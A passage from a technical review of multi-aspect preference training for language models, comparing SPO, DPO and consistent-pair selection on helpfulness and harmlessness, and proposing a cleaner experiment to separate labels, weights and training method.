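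The constant $\alpha$ acts as a weight on the earlier aspect. When Lou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on helpfulness and then harmlessness, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 increased its average helpfulness reward from 1.42 to 6.82 and lowered its harmlessness reward from 2.29 to 1.18. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, helpfulness rose only to 7.13, while harmlessness fell to −1.42.

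The researchers then compared SPO with DPO on a single aspect. They had altered the training data to make the aspects conflict more, for example by adding harmless but unhelpful refusals. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred SPO's answers:

| Test questions | Model size | Against helpfulness-only DPO | Against harmlessness-only DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-helpful (helpfulness) | 7B | 47.9% | 64.6% |
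| | 13B | 47.2% | 64.0% |
| AlpacaEval (helpfulness) | 7B | 47.7% | 68.6% |
| | 13B | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| HH-harmless (harmlessness) | 7B | 63.3% | 48.1% |
| | 13B | 76.1% | 51.8% |
| SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 7B | 65.8% | 46.3% |
| | 13B | 77.6% | 51.0% |

In six of the eight comparisons on the aspect a model was trained on, single-aspect training did slightly better than SPO, but it was clearly worse on the other aspect every time. In Lu and Jiang's mathematics runs, training on accuracy alone also gave the highest accuracy. Whether training on several aspects beats training on one therefore depends on whether the test measures an aspect that single-aspect training left out.

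Lou and colleagues also compared SPO with DPO trained on a single mixed label. SPO won easily, with 87.3% on HH-helpful for the 7B model, but the mixed label was a weak baseline. It put harmlessness first, and when both responses were harmless, the winner was chosen at random, so the labels for those pairs contained no information about helpfulness. Using helpfulness to decide those pairs would have been a fairer test of a single label.

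In one test, SPO trained a model on four HelpSteer2 aspects in turn: helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. The model won 56.2% of comparisons against a DPO model trained only on helpfulness, 56.0% against one trained only on correctness, 70.1% for coherence and 61.0% for verbosity. The DPO models trained on the narrow aspects, coherence and verbosity, were easier to beat than those trained on helpfulness and correctness, which are nearly the same in that dataset.

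But SPO had more training than the single-aspect models. With two epochs (passes through the data) per aspect, as in the paper's general settings, it would have had eight in total, while each single-aspect model would have had two. Lou and colleagues also ran the same sequence without the constraint, for the same amount of training. SPO won 57.3% of comparisons with that model on helpfulness, 55.3% on correctness, 57.6% on coherence and 49.4% on verbosity, the last aspect in the sequence. The constraint therefore seems to prevent some forgetting. Training a model on helpfulness alone for eight epochs would show whether the extra aspects also helped.

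### Training on pairs where the aspects agree

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, changed the training pairs instead of the loss. They call a pair consistent if the chosen response scores higher on every aspect. By their count, the response chosen for helpfulness is not the more harmless one in about 40% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Their experiments began with a Llama 3 model already trained for harmlessness with DPO. They trained it further on helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback, then measured the share of harmless answers to a set of harmful requests and how often GPT-4o preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of the model before any preference training. Training on all the pairs lowered the harmless share from 90.4% to 56.5% and raised the helpfulness win rate from 35.9% to 72.3%. Training on only the consistent pairs gave a harmless share of 91.0% but a win rate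 of only 43.4%. The smaller gain may be partly due to having fewer training pairs.

To avoid losing data, Xu and colleagues sampled eight new responses for each prompt and added the original two. They scored all ten for both aspects, using two DPO-trained models as reward models. From the consistent pairs, they then took the one with the largest difference in helpfulness. They also tried other ways of choosing pairs. These are the results with HelpSteer2 prompts and ordinary DPO:

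| Pairs for the helpfulness stage | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original HelpSteer2 pairs | 71.2% | 60.2% |
| New pairs: largest difference in helpfulness | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| New pairs: highest and lowest average score | 80.8% | 55.4% |
| New pairs: largest difference in helpfulness among consistent pairs | 84.2% | 62.9% |

The last three rows are a cleaner comparison than most because they use the same prompts, training method and way of generating candidate responses. The second row uses only helpfulness to choose the pairs. Adding the consistency rule raised the harmless share by 14.2 points and lowered the win rate by 6.7 points. In a weighted average of the two percentages, the rule is an improvement only when harmlessness has more than about 32% of the weight.

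Choosing pairs by average score is a weighted sum with equal weights. It raised the harmless share by 10.8 points but lowered the win rate by 14.2, which is a net gain only if harmlessness counts for more than about 57% of the total. It also did worse than the consistency rule on both measures. This doesn't show that weighted sums are a poor way to choose pairs, because Xu and colleagues tested only equal weights. The two reward models' scores may have had different spreads, so harmlessness may have dominated the average. If it did, a smaller weight on it would have helped.

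The table also shows how much each change improved the average of the two measures, which Xu and colleagues use to summarize each model. Replacing the original pairs with new ones chosen for helpfulness raised this average from 65.7 to 69.8, and adding the consistency rule raised it to 73.5. About half of the total gain therefore came from the new responses and the larger differences between them, rather than from agreement between aspects.

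Replacing the original HelpSteer2 pairs with the new consistent pairs raised the average score by about 8 to 10 points with every method, while SPO's constraint added about half a point over two-stage DPO. The average rose from 65.7 to 73.5 for two-stage DPO, from 66.2 to 73.9 for SPO and from 58.2 to 68.5 for MODPO.

Consistent pairs, in which one response wins on every aspect, become rarer as the number of aspects grows. If two responses were equally likely to win on each aspect, and the aspects were independent, half of pairs would be consistent with two aspects, but only 6% with five. In practice, Xu and colleagues found a consistent pair for every prompt with two aspects and for all but 30 prompts with three. They did not test more than three.

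### Labels, weights and training methods

These studies mix three questions: whether separate aspect scores contain useful information that an overall label lacks, whether the weights combine that information well, and whether a new training method, such as rewarding individual sentences, works better regardless of what the scores contain.

The table shows what changed in each comparison:

| Comparison | Information in the labels | Weights | Training method | Other differences |
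|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-DPO and 1D-DPO | Changed | Changed | Same | Finer scale, less noise |
| Reward models for five aspects and for helpfulness | Changed | Changed | Same | Learning rate |
| New preferences and converted helpfulness ratings | Changed | None | Same | Possibly different pairs |
| Fine-Grained RLHF and overall preferences | Changed | Changed | Changed | Amount of text each annotator read |
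| SPO and single-aspect DPO | Changed | Changed | Changed | Amount of training |
| Consistent pairs and helpfulness pairs | Changed | None | Same | Smaller differences in helpfulness |

Only two of these six comparisons involve neither explicit weights nor a change of method. One concerns a better overall label, and the other shows a trade-off between two aspects. None of the six shows that a weighted sum of several aspects gives better answers overall than an equally careful single score.

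Experiments in earlier sections show why whether several aspects help should be treated as a separate question from how to combine them. In *Preference Orchestrator*, four separate rewards did worse on Arena-Hard than one overall reward when weighted equally, but better when the weights were predicted. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics worked best without a formula for combining the criteria, so detailed criteria can be useful even when fixed weights are not the best way to use them.

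### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would use the same prompts, candidate responses, base model and judge throughout, and vary only how the judge's ratings become a score:

| Version | Score for each response |
|---|---|
| A | One overall rating |
| B | The average of five overall ratings |
| C | One overall rating, given after the judge has rated five aspects |
| D | The five aspect ratings with equal weights |
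| E | The five aspect ratings with weights fitted to people's choices |

Comparing A with B measures the benefit of less noise and a finer scale. Comparing B with C shows whether thinking about separate aspects adds information, since both end in an overall verdict and use about the same amount of compute. Comparing D with E isolates the choice of weights, and comparing C with E shows whether a fixed formula does better than the judge's own weighing. To test the training method, the researchers would train every version with both ordinary DPO and a sentence-level method, for the same number of steps.

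Before training, researchers should count how many pairs the versions rank differently. If versions B and E agree on 97% of pairs, the trained models will probably be too similar to tell apart. The data would then need more pairs in which aspects conflict, such as a clear answer with a factual error and an accurate one that is hard to follow. The test prompts should also include such cases.

Every version should have the same number of trial runs for choosing settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate, and these runs should use separate prompts. The people whose preferences determine the weights in version E should not judge the final test, and none of their prompts should appear in it.

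The experiment also needs repeat runs. If the scores of identical training runs have a standard deviation of one point, five runs per version give a standard error of 0.63 points for the difference between two versions, so a difference would have to exceed about 1.3 points to be convincing. Confirming a half-point gap like the one between 2D-DPO and 1D-DPO would take about 32 runs of each version, even if the test were large enough to add no error of its own.

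For the final test, people should compare the models' answers without knowing which version produced them, because aspect scores alone would not show which answers people prefer. Other raters should check each aspect separately, because an overall verdict can hide a loss on one aspect.
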